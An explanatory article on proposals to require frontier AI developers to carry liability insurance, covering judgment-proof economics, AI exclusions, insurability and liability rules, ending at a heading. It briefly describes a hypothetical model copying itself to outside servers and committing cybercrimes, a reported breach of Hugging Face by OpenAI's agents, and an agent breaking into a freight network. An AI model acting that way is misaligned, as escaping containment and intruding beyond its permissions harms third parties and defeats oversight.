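# Insurance requirements for advanced AI: how they would work and when they would have to be in place

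## What an insurance requirement is and why one is proposed for advanced AI

An insurance requirement is a legal duty to hold insurance, or some other accepted proof of ability to pay, as a condition of an activity. Nearly every US state places such a duty on car owners, and contractors and nuclear operators work under similar rules. Some legal scholars want to extend it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so that there is money to compensate third parties (people who are neither the developer nor its customers) for harm those models may do. As of October 2026 this is still a proposal, and *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) treats it as something Congress has yet to enact. The issue has grown more pressing, however. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported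 in October that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up a conflict over who bears the cost.

### The basic terms

Liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder does to others. If a driver knocks down a cyclist and owes the cyclist for the hospital bill, the driver's insurer pays it. The premium is the price of the cover, say $1,200 a year. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first. With a $500 deductible, the insurer pays $1,500 of a $2,000 claim. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $50,000 and the cyclist's injuries cost $80,000, the driver owes the other $30,000, and the cyclist bears that loss if the driver has no money. Much of the argument about AI concerns losses like this, which exceed the insurance and which the person responsible can't pay.

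Insurance is one form of financial security, which is any proof that a party can pay for harm it causes. A tenant's deposit is a familiar example, because the landlord holds the money before anything breaks. A company might offer an insurance policy, a bond, a letter of credit, ring-fenced funds or approved self-insurance. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. An insurer that covers every house in one coastal town could not survive a bad hurricane alone, so it pays a larger company to take on part of the loss.

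Insurance can also change behaviour for the worse. Moral hazard occurs when people take less care because someone else will pay, as when the owner of a fully insured phone stops bothering with a case. Adverse selection occurs when the people at highest risk buy the most cover. For example, people who already know they need dental work sign up for dental insurance, the premium rises, and people with good teeth drop out.

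### Three aims, and other ways to reach each of them

Advocates claim that an insurance requirement would compensate victims, make developers take into account the harm they might cause, and give an outside party a reason to inspect them. It helps to consider these aims separately, because each could be pursued in a cheaper or simpler way.

Liability insurers already pay about 90% of all compensation that victims receive in tort cases (civil lawsuits over wrongs other than broken contracts), according to an estimate cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Public funds can also compensate victims. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, draws mainly on a fixed tax per barrel of oil. Trout considers funds of this kind the worst arrangement for moral hazard, because a careful company pays the same tax as a careless one.

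A separate aim is to make developers take account of the harm their models cause. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil describes the risk to outsiders as an externality, a cost that the product's price doesn't include. For example, OpenAI could sell a model to a customer whose use of it hurts someone who took no part in the sale. Liability moves that cost back to the developer, provided the developer can pay. Requiring developers to hold large assets of their own would serve this aim without an insurer.

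Neither a fund nor an asset rule supplies an inspector who loses money by being wrong. This is the centre of Weil's case. He compares insurers with independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that would check a developer's safety practices without bearing its losses. Under the leading proposals developers would choose and pay their own IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to grade gently. An insurer that grades gently pays the claims. The historical precedents are old ones. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, go back to the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and spread fire-prevention practices. (Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and risk models for AI insurance, and Trout works with it, so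 they have a commercial interest in the answer.)

An insurance requirement presupposes that developers are liable when their systems do harm. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticised the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs, and warned that insurance likely will not work without liability. An insurer that expects no claims has no risk to price and no reason to inspect developers. Whether developers should pay for all harm they cause (strict liability) or only for harm caused by carelessness (negligence) is a separate design choice.

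### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay a court award in full. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000. Such a person will take too little care and will engage in some activities that are not worth their risk. Shavell's corporate example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

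The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has $50bn that a court could recover, and that one of its systems has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500bn accident. A precaution costing $0.3bn a year, perhaps stronger containment of models during testing, would cut that chance to 0.5%. The ordinary test is whether the precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is how *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) defines a cost-justified precaution.

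| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $500bn | $50bn |
| Expected yearly loss at 1% | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Expected yearly loss at 0.5% | $2.5bn | $0.25bn |
| Yearly value of the precaution | $2.5bn | $0.25bn |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Net gain | $2.2bn | −$0.05bn |

The precaution is worth more than eight times its cost, but a developer that looks only at its own money skips it. The developer would make the same choice if the accident cost $5 trillion instead of $500bn, because the right-hand column would stay the same. It doesn't need assets equal to the whole harm before it behaves well, though. It would buy this precaution once it had $60bn at stake.

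One complication for the theory is that a nearly insolvent firm gets its precautions at a discount, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to victims after an accident. Trout reports this and agrees with Shavell that it matters little for rare catastrophes. In the example, the discount is 0.5% of $0.3bn, or $1.5 million a year, which is too small to change the result.

Suppose the developer must also carry $20bn of cover, on top of its own $50bn. If the insurer can verify the precaution, adopting it cuts the part of the premium that reflects expected claims from $0.2bn to $0.1bn. Adding the $0.25bn reduction in the developer's own expected loss brings the total saving to $0.35bn, which is now more than the precaution costs. Cover for 4% of the harm can therefore be enough to change the decision. But if the precaution cost $0.4bn, the developer would still skip it, at a large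 expected loss to everyone else.

This reasoning holds only if the insurer verifies that the developer has taken the precaution. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the precaution is again worth only $0.25bn to the developer. For accidents with damages within the policy limit, the developer has less incentive to take care than it would without insurance, because it bears only the deductible. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds more generally that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot. He adds that such requirements may keep out parties with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile, which for AI would mean small laboratories.

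Environmental research gives the theory some support. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, and a study of oil and gas drilling that found mandatory insurance improved outcomes.

### Why developers may not buy enough cover on their own

Even a prudent company might not buy this insurance voluntarily. In the example, full cover for a 1% chance of a $500bn loss would cost at least $5bn a year, while the developer expects to lose only $0.5bn a year if uninsured. Nine-tenths of the premium would therefore pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell made the same point with smaller numbers, which put the share at seven-tenths, and in his model a party that cares only about its average financial outcome buys no cover at all.

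Companies buy liability insurance because business customers often insist on it and because insurers provide useful services such as handling claims. These are reasons to insure against ordinary mishaps, but they give companies little reason to insure against the worst accidents.

Developers may also misjudge the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects a winner's curse, in which the developers that pull ahead are disproportionately those that underestimated the danger. A premium would replace a vague future cost with a definite annual bill, which is harder for an optimistic founder to dismiss. Trout also cites adverse selection as a reason to make insurance compulsory, since a universal requirement stops safer firms from leaving the pool. This second reason now looks weaker, because Trout's 2025 article reports evidence from other markets that cautious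 people sometimes buy more insurance. In that case, a mandate may simply transfer money from the cautious to the overconfident. Nobody knows which pattern would hold for AI companies.

Researchers disagree about how much of the case for an insurance requirement rests on judgment-proofness (developers being unable to pay all the damages they might owe), and the answer affects how a requirement should be designed. Trout concluded in 2025, contrary to his earlier work, that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion among the largest developers. He thinks the race for market share, overconfidence, underinvestment in safety research that rivals can copy, and neglect of the industry's shared reputation matter more. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash to cover a major accident.

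I̶t is worth being careful about what this establishes.

Trout tests developers against a $20bn liability because he takes that to be about the most insurers could cover. A company that can absorb $20bn may still be judgment-proof against the $500bn accident in the table. His result is therefore better evidence of how little insurance can add to what a very rich company already has at stake than of whether the judgment-proof problem exists. If he is right, holding more money will not change much by itself, and a requirement is useful because of the pricing and inspection that come with it. For this reason he wants to bar pure captives, which are insurers that a developer owns and that insure only that developer.

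### Four classes of harm

What a requirement can do depends on the size of the loss.

Ordinary losses are small and fairly frequent. Trout's examples include a consumer who suffers minor harm from following a model's faulty advice, and a model that reproduces someone else's copyrighted material. Existing policies probably cover most of these losses.

The insurable layer sits above them and consists of large losses that private insurers have the capital to pay. Trout imagines a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He estimates that one company could get at most about $20bn in combined cover; in the 2024 interview, Weil put the top of the market nearer $10bn. Weil's proposed requirement targets this layer.

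The next category is losses too large for private capital to cover. Weil illustrates the scale with COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he describes an AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, after which further harm would make no difference to the company's finances. The $500bn accident is also in this category. Private insurance could pay the first part of such losses, and the rest would need a government backstop (a public promise to pay part of the losses above what private insurance covers) or some way of sharing the bill among developers.

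The last kind of loss is one after which no court could function, including human extinction. There would be no one left to sue, or no institution able to collect. For these losses, and for those too large to collect, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages earlier, after a near miss, which is an event that did limited harm but could easily have become a catastrophe.

Insurance might still reduce the uninsurable risks indirectly. Weil argues that the measures an insurer would demand, such as security against model theft, containment during testing and monitoring of AI agents' actions, would largely be the same ones that prevent the worst outcomes. He points to the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where the problems were weakened safeguards and failed containment. The argument is reasonable and this one incident fits it, but nobody has measured how much the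 extreme risk falls when the insurable risk does.

### Who is for it and who is against

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the leading academic advocate of mandatory cover, and pairs it with liability reform and public oversight of the extreme risks. Trout favours a narrow mandate for catastrophic harm to third parties, ideally with cover from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would also enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) supports a stronger AI insurance market because it would speed up adoption.

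The main sceptics are Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. They expect insurers to price by company size and sector, as cyber insurers do, and to exclude or cap catastrophic losses. They therefore think only regulation in advance would make developers much safer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers that join a private governance scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in October 2026, objects that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It calls for licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal authority to stop a dangerous activity, alongside liability and financial backstops.

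## What insurers cover today and where the cover stops

The insurance market at the end of 2026 mostly supports the sceptics' prediction that insurers will exclude or cap the worst AI losses. This evidence is early, and it is messy because insurers never meant to sell most of the AI cover now in force.

A business usually holds several liability policies. General liability insurance pays for injuries, property damage and some defamation claims. Errors-and-omissions insurance pays for mistakes in professional services, and separate policies cover cyberattacks and claims against directors. Insurers wrote much of this wording before generative AI was in wide use, so it doesn't mention AI. If a retailer's chatbot gives a customer wrong instructions for wiring a lamp and the house burns down, the retailer's insurer will probably pay, because the policy covers property damage and doesn't exclude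 chatbots. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) describes other cases, such as a hiring tool that discriminates, which may fall under employment practices insurance.

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this silent category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times. Allen reports a similar share for AI agents alone, citing a July 2026 study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither estimate is neutral, because Aon and AIUC both earn money when companies buy explicit AI cover.

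Silent cover can compensate victims, but it does nothing else that advocates want from an insurance requirement. The insurer charged no premium for the AI risk and asked no questions about it, so the policyholder gains nothing by being careful. Policyholders may also be wrong about what their policies cover. In early 2025, the insurance industry's think tank surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers and found that more than 60% of medium and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI (Geneva Association, 2025). According to Hindustan Times, a 2026 report by the think tank Rand concluded that AI losses fit existing insurance categories badly and leave room for disputes over who pays.

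### How exclusions remove silent cover

An insurer that wants to stop covering AI files an exclusion with state regulators and, once they approve it, can add it to a policy at renewal. Most US commercial insurers borrow their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced two optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which aicentral's *The coverage gap* compares. Form CG 40 47 excludes claims for bodily injury and for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. If a retailer's chatbot gives bad wiring advice and someone is injured, the retailer is still covered under a policy with CG 40 48, but not under one with CG 40 47. If the chatbot defames a competitor, both forms exclude the claim.

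Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a plaintiff would only have to allege that AI was involved for the insurer to refuse to pay. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Regulators have mostly agreed to these requests. Allen cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, filed across 49 states by mid-2026. That total could come from a fairly small number of insurers, since 60 insurers filing in 40 states each would produce 2,400.

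Both figures count filings or permissions, not policies that carry an exclusion, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of businesses have lost their cover. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion, and a spokesman told the Journal that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. But many insurers can now add an exclusion, and a large AI loss would give them all a reason to do so at the next renewal.

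Allen also relies on a chart in the Geneva Association's report that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. He counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The chart is weaker evidence of insurers' retreat than he suggests, because many of the combinations would not be covered with or without AI. Nobody expects an employment policy to pay for a product recall, for example. The Geneva Association also adapted the chart from work that Aon published in 2023, well before the new exclusions.

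Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposed the exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such terms. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion would create confusion, Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Studer's best argument, as Saini reports it, is that AI will become impossible to separate from the chain of events behind any loss. A broad exclusion could then remove most of a policy's cover. Doyle added that there have been very few claims so far, which supports Marsh's view that insurers are overreacting but also leaves insurers with little to base a price on.

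Insurers still took different approaches to AI after the letter. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. In December, the cyber insurer Coalition instead announced endorsements that explicitly confirm AI cover, according to *Markets/Coverages* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

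### What specialist insurers sell

A few insurers sell cover written for AI. Allen describes the main products, and Hindustan Times gives the limit for Munich Re.

| Seller | What it sells | Largest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level | $50m |
| AIUC | Dedicated AI cover; the voice-AI company ElevenLabs is a customer | $50m |
| Armilla | Cover for underperforming models, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25m |
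| Testudo | Cover for lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | – |
| CFC | Explicit AI wording in seven existing product lines | – |

These products suit a company that uses AI for a defined task. Munich Re's product works much like a quality guarantee, and some versions cover the customer's own losses even if no one has sued. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the policyholder can't explain. Both conditions are hard for a frontier model to meet, because it has no single purpose and its developer can't fully explain it. Anthropic acknowledges in its stock-market filing that developers can't fully control what their models produce.

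### What the laboratories have

Frontier developers hold the usual corporate policies, which may carry the same exclusions as other companies' policies. If a developer's general liability policy includes CG 40 47, that policy would not cover injuries caused by the developer's main product.

The only public figure for dedicated cover is for OpenAI, which has secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that Allen cites. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost five times as much, $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds. Specialist insurers told the Journal that the largest developers may face liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a product to sell, but even if they exaggerate, the gap between liabilities and cover is large. AIUC has estimated the direct damage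 from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports, and OpenAI's cover would pay at most 0.3% of that.

Allen and others cite a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. *Gallagher Re: AI Risks Expose Gaps in Insurance Coverage* reports a total of just over 700 by the end of that period, so the starting point was only about 65. Lawsuits are increasing, but insurers are extrapolating from a small number of cases, many of them unresolved.

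OpenAI's $300 million is also far below the $10 billion (Weil) or $20 billion (Trout) that insurers might provide to one company. Reaching Trout's figure would take 400 of today's largest specialist policies. His figure is the capital that insurers might commit under good conditions, and no AI company has shown that it can buy that much coverage.

### The nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in 2025.

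| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The Geneva Association's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge unless someone systematically checks the outputs |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Misinformation or regulatory fines could make claims unusually large |
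| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Knowledge close to the customer's own | Insurers struggle to verify systems and safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits that customers find worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
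| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Clear and stable law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the summary of the Geneva Association's research, rates generative AI as failing three criteria: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. Allen's detailed section lists the same three failures and counts five other criteria as strained and one as satisfied. His summary gives the same counts, but his first key judgment puts all six remaining criteria at risk. In one place he also lists loss frequency among the failures instead of average loss. The Geneva Association calls the ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

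Allen illustrates the problem of average loss with four cases: about 800 Canadian dollars for an Air Canada chatbot's mistaken promise, $25 million lost by the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. He attributes all four to systems that generate false content, but Arup was the victim of a deepfake fraud and Anthropic settled a copyright case. An insurer would price these kinds of claim separately. The range of losses for any one kind is probably narrower than his comparison implies, but still wide enough to worry an insurer.

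Allen considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market found that insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI. In the Geneva Association's report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine explains why AI risk is harder to assess than cyber risk. An underwriter can learn a good deal about a company's security from public data, but AI systems sit inside the company and keep changing after the insurer has assessed them.

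The assessment concerns ordinary businesses that use generative AI, and the results would be different for a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer. Loss frequency would look much worse, because catastrophes will hopefully always be too rare to provide the good statistics that chatbot errors may soon provide. Information asymmetry might be easier to fix, because there are only a few frontier developers and an insurer could inspect each one. AXA XL already covers some companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that use someone else's, and Allen thinks this is because companies with their own models are easier to check. The obstacle is access to the models. Allen cites a June 2026 Gallagher Re analysis, which found that restricted releases, such as that of Anthropic's Mythos model, leave underwriters unable to judge what the most capable systems can do.

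### Why one model can produce thousands of claims

Insurance works by pooling losses that are mostly unrelated. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, and the number will rarely be far from that. With $130 million available, it could pay every claim in more than 99 years out of 100.

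Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same model, and that the 1% is the chance that the model develops a defect that harms all of them. The average yearly loss is still $100 million. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year there are 10,000, worth $10 billion. The $130 million would cover 1.3% of that. The insurer can't fix this by signing up more customers who use the same model, since each one makes the bad year worse. Reinsurance also helps less than usual, because reinsurers have taken on the same risk from other insurers.

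Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of losses caused by one provider's mistake, aicentral reports. Real cases would fall somewhere between the two examples above, because companies use different versions of a model and some would catch the error. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, one provider's mistake in conventional software caused losses at many companies. Judging by Doyle's remark about how few claims there have been, insurers have no AI event of this kind to learn from yet.

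This problem mainly affects insurers that cover a model's users. A policy sold to the developer can have a single overall limit, so an insurer that sells $50 million of cover can lose no more than $50 million on that policy, however many people are harmed. But the same insurer may hold silent exposure to thousands of the developer's customers. Contracts shift losses to those customers. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the previous 12 months of fees. An insurer that can't measure its exposure to the customers has good reason to offer the developer very little cover.

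### Missing buyers and missing sellers

Developers may have so little catastrophe cover because they do not want it or because insurers do not offer it. A requirement to insure would address the first problem directly and the second only in part.

There is more direct evidence that insurers aren't supplying enough cover. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Kalinich has also said that the industry lacks the capacity to insure frontier developers.

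Lewin-Smith's account can be reconciled with the theory that developers won't insure against losses larger than their assets, if what developers want is cover for lawsuits they would otherwise pay for themselves, such as copyright claims. The theory predicts weak demand only for cover against losses that would bankrupt the developer, and none of these accounts shows a developer trying to buy that. The Geneva Association found that over 90% of the businesses it surveyed wanted AI insurance, but those were mostly users protecting themselves. Developers also have a reason to buy small policies, because investors and regulators can take even a low-limit policy as evidence that an outsider has examined the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, so that reassurance may be worth more to them than the payout.

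A requirement would create buyers who must purchase coverage even when the premium looks high. Insurers would then have a reason to hire specialists and raise capital for this market, which might narrow the gap between $300 million and Trout's $20 billion, though no one knows by how much. A requirement could also make developers open their systems to underwriters, which would ease the information problem. But it can't supply decades of claims data, make losses from a shared model independent, or produce private capital for a $500 billion accident. Allen wants Congress to prepare, in stages, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that the private market can't cover.

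Nobody sells $20 billion of cover, so if lawmakers demanded that much immediately, developers would probably have to set aside their own money or stop. If a vaguely worded law required only that developers "carry liability insurance", a developer could comply with an ordinary general liability policy that has the CG 40 47 exclusion attached, and people injured by its models would have no claim on the insurer.

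## The liability that the insurance would cover

An insurance requirement achieves little unless another rule makes developers liable for harm. If an AI agent wrecks a stranger's computer network and a court finds the developer not liable, the developer's insurer owes nothing, however large the policy.

In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI in April 2025 and addressed to California's working group, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that forcing a company to buy cover doesn't make up for missing liability. Without liability, the premium stops tracking the danger, because the insurer prices the chance of a payout, not the chance of harm. Payouts can disappear because existing law has gaps, legislators grant new immunities, a federal law overrides state law, or nobody enforces the rules.

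Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage their emissions cause. They would not tax AI risk directly, because they think nobody can measure it before harm occurs. This is also a problem for their own case, since an insurer has to estimate the same risk to set a premium. They concede that the difficulty of modelling may limit what insurance can do. But an insurer at least loses money if its estimate is too low.

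Insurance needs a legal duty to pay, but that duty doesn't have to come from ordinary tort law. A statute can entitle victims to payment without a lawsuit. In US states with no-fault car insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries no matter who caused the crash. Trout reports that studies found no conclusive evidence of more accidents in these states than in others.

### Negligence and strict liability

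Suppose, using invented figures, that a retailer uses a frontier developer's AI agent to find cheaper shipping. The agent breaks into a freight company's network to read its prices. In the process it disables the network, which costs the freight company $1 billion. The freight company has no contract with the developer or the retailer. If such an accident has a 1% chance each year, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

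Suppose the freight company would win 30% of the time under negligence, where it must prove that the developer was careless, and 80% of the time under strict liability, where it only has to prove that the developer's system caused the loss. A monitoring tool that no developer uses yet would halve the chance of an accident and cost $3 million a year.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
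| Expected yearly claims without the tool | $3m | $8m |
| Expected yearly claims with the tool | $1.5m | $4m |
| Premium saved by using the tool | $1.5m | $4m |
| Yearly cost of the tool | $3m | $3m |
| Does the developer buy it? | No | Yes |

The premiums here include only expected claims, and the insurer can check that the developer is using the tool. The tool is worth buying because it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, but only strict liability gives the developer enough reason to buy it.

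In theory, a negligence rule should produce the same result. Skipping a precaution that is worth its cost counts as careless, so the developer would owe the full loss whenever it went without the tool. In practice, Trout argues, courts mostly compare a company with its industry's best practices, and no other developer uses the tool.

US courts can go further. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The freight company could make the same argument about the monitoring tool if it found out that the tool existed and could show that the tool would have stopped the agent.

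Geistfeld (2026) reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars have concluded that AI decisions are too opaque for most victims to prove negligence or a product defect. This is a practical argument for strict liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, also argues from precedent. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for any resulting injuries, even after taking reasonable precautions, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

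Strict liability would raise premiums, since expected claims in the example go from $3 million to $8 million. It might also make claims easier to predict, because they would no longer depend on whether a court thought the developer had been careful enough. Trout concludes from the near collapse of the US liability insurance market in the 1970s and 1980s that insurers need the law to be stable or to change slowly. If a court first adopted strict liability after an accident, insurers would have to pay strict liability claims on policies they had priced for negligence. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests announcing in advance that strict liability is available.

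### Why a single insurer might prefer low standards

Trout warns that a negligence rule could give a monopoly insurer a reason to keep safety standards low. Suppose one insurer covers five developers like the one in the example, and one of them adopts the monitoring tool. The insurer's expected claims from that developer fall by $1.5 million a year. But courts may now expect every developer to have the tool. Until the other four install it, they are much easier to sue, and the expected annual claims from each could rise from $3 million towards $8 million. The insurer's expected claims from those four could therefore rise by as much as $20 million a year in total.

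Under strict liability this doesn't happen, because the other four already owe damages for the accidents they cause, so claims only fall if the tool spreads. Trout concludes that under negligence, insurers "will help raise the floor, but not necessarily the bar", meaning that they want every developer to meet the current standard but may not want the standard to rise.

Trout calls this a theoretical risk and gives reasons why it might not matter much. If insurance is compulsory, the insurer keeps its customers even when the risk falls close to zero. It can also profit from standards that rise gradually, because claims then fall predictably. Still, the problem is serious for his own plan, since he wants one mutual or insurance pool to cover all the leading developers. That plan depends on strict liability more than a competitive insurance market would.

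A negligence rule can also encourage secrecy. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information about their customers' security. If AI insurers did the same, other developers couldn't learn from an accident. Strict liability makes evidence of carelessness less important, although a developer would still have a reason to hide evidence that its system was involved.

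### Exclusive liability and caps

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes a special liability rule for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). The developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive (the developer alone is liable, which lawyers call channelling) and limited (the law caps what the developer owes).

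Harvard College's (2026) notice of a talk by Weil describes a different framework, which combines strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Suppose the agent in the example had disabled hundreds of freight companies and hospitals, causing $500 billion of harm.

| | Trout's critical AI occurrence | Weil's strict liability without immunity |
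|---|---|---|
| Whom victims can sue | The developer only | The developer, and anyone else who is liable under ordinary law |
| What the developer can owe | Damages up to a cap | The whole loss |
| Premiums | Higher than under negligence, but one policy covers the event | Higher than under negligence, and other defendants need their own cover |
| The developer's reason to take care | Grows with the harm, up to the cap or its ability to pay | Grows with the harm, up to its ability to pay |
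| The retailer's reason to take care | Weak | Stronger, if victims can sue it |

Exclusive liability makes better use of scarce insurance. If victims could sue the developer, the retailer and the data centre, each would want cover, and insurers would have to set aside capital for all three. If insurers are willing to risk $20 billion on an event, exclusive liability lets them use the whole amount to cover the developer. Trout notes that insurers can be held liable when they provide serious help with reducing risk, so exclusive liability could also make them more willing to give safety advice.

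The drawback is that the retailer would lose nothing, even if it gave the agent far too much access. Trout answers that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that operators have less influence as models become more autonomous. This is convincing when an agent breaks into a network on its own initiative, but much less so when the operator switched off the agent's safeguards. A developer could respond by charging careless customers more. Weil and Arnold favour letting companies divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate.

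The effect of a cap depends on its level. Trout would set it well above what a developer could pay, and suggests that liability beyond $200 billion would probably reduce activity without improving care. The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion of its own and $20 billion of cover, so it and its insurer can lose at most $70 billion between them, and a $200 billion cap would not change that. With a $20 billion cap, however, the insurance would cover the whole liability and the developer's own money would be safe. The $0.3 billion precaution that halves a 1% risk would then be worth only $0.1 billion a year instead of $0.35 billion, and the developer would skip it.

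The two proposals therefore give this developer nearly the same incentive, but they would affect a richer company differently. Trout puts the net assets of the largest technology companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For a company with $400 billion at stake, halving the same risk is worth $2 billion a year without a cap and $1 billion with a $200 billion cap. A precaution costing $1.5 billion a year would be worth taking only without the cap. Trout thinks few such precautions exist, but he has no measurements to support this.

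He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. That is true if someone has to insure the entire liability. But the policy limit already restricts what the insurer can lose, so capping liability above that limit would do little to reduce the premium. Such a cap mainly helps the developer's shareholders and whoever covers losses above the policy limit.

Other proposals would deal with those losses without a cap. For example, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes making frontier companies jointly liable for damages that one of them cannot pay, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes compulsory government cover with fees based on risk.

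### Causation, misuse and open models

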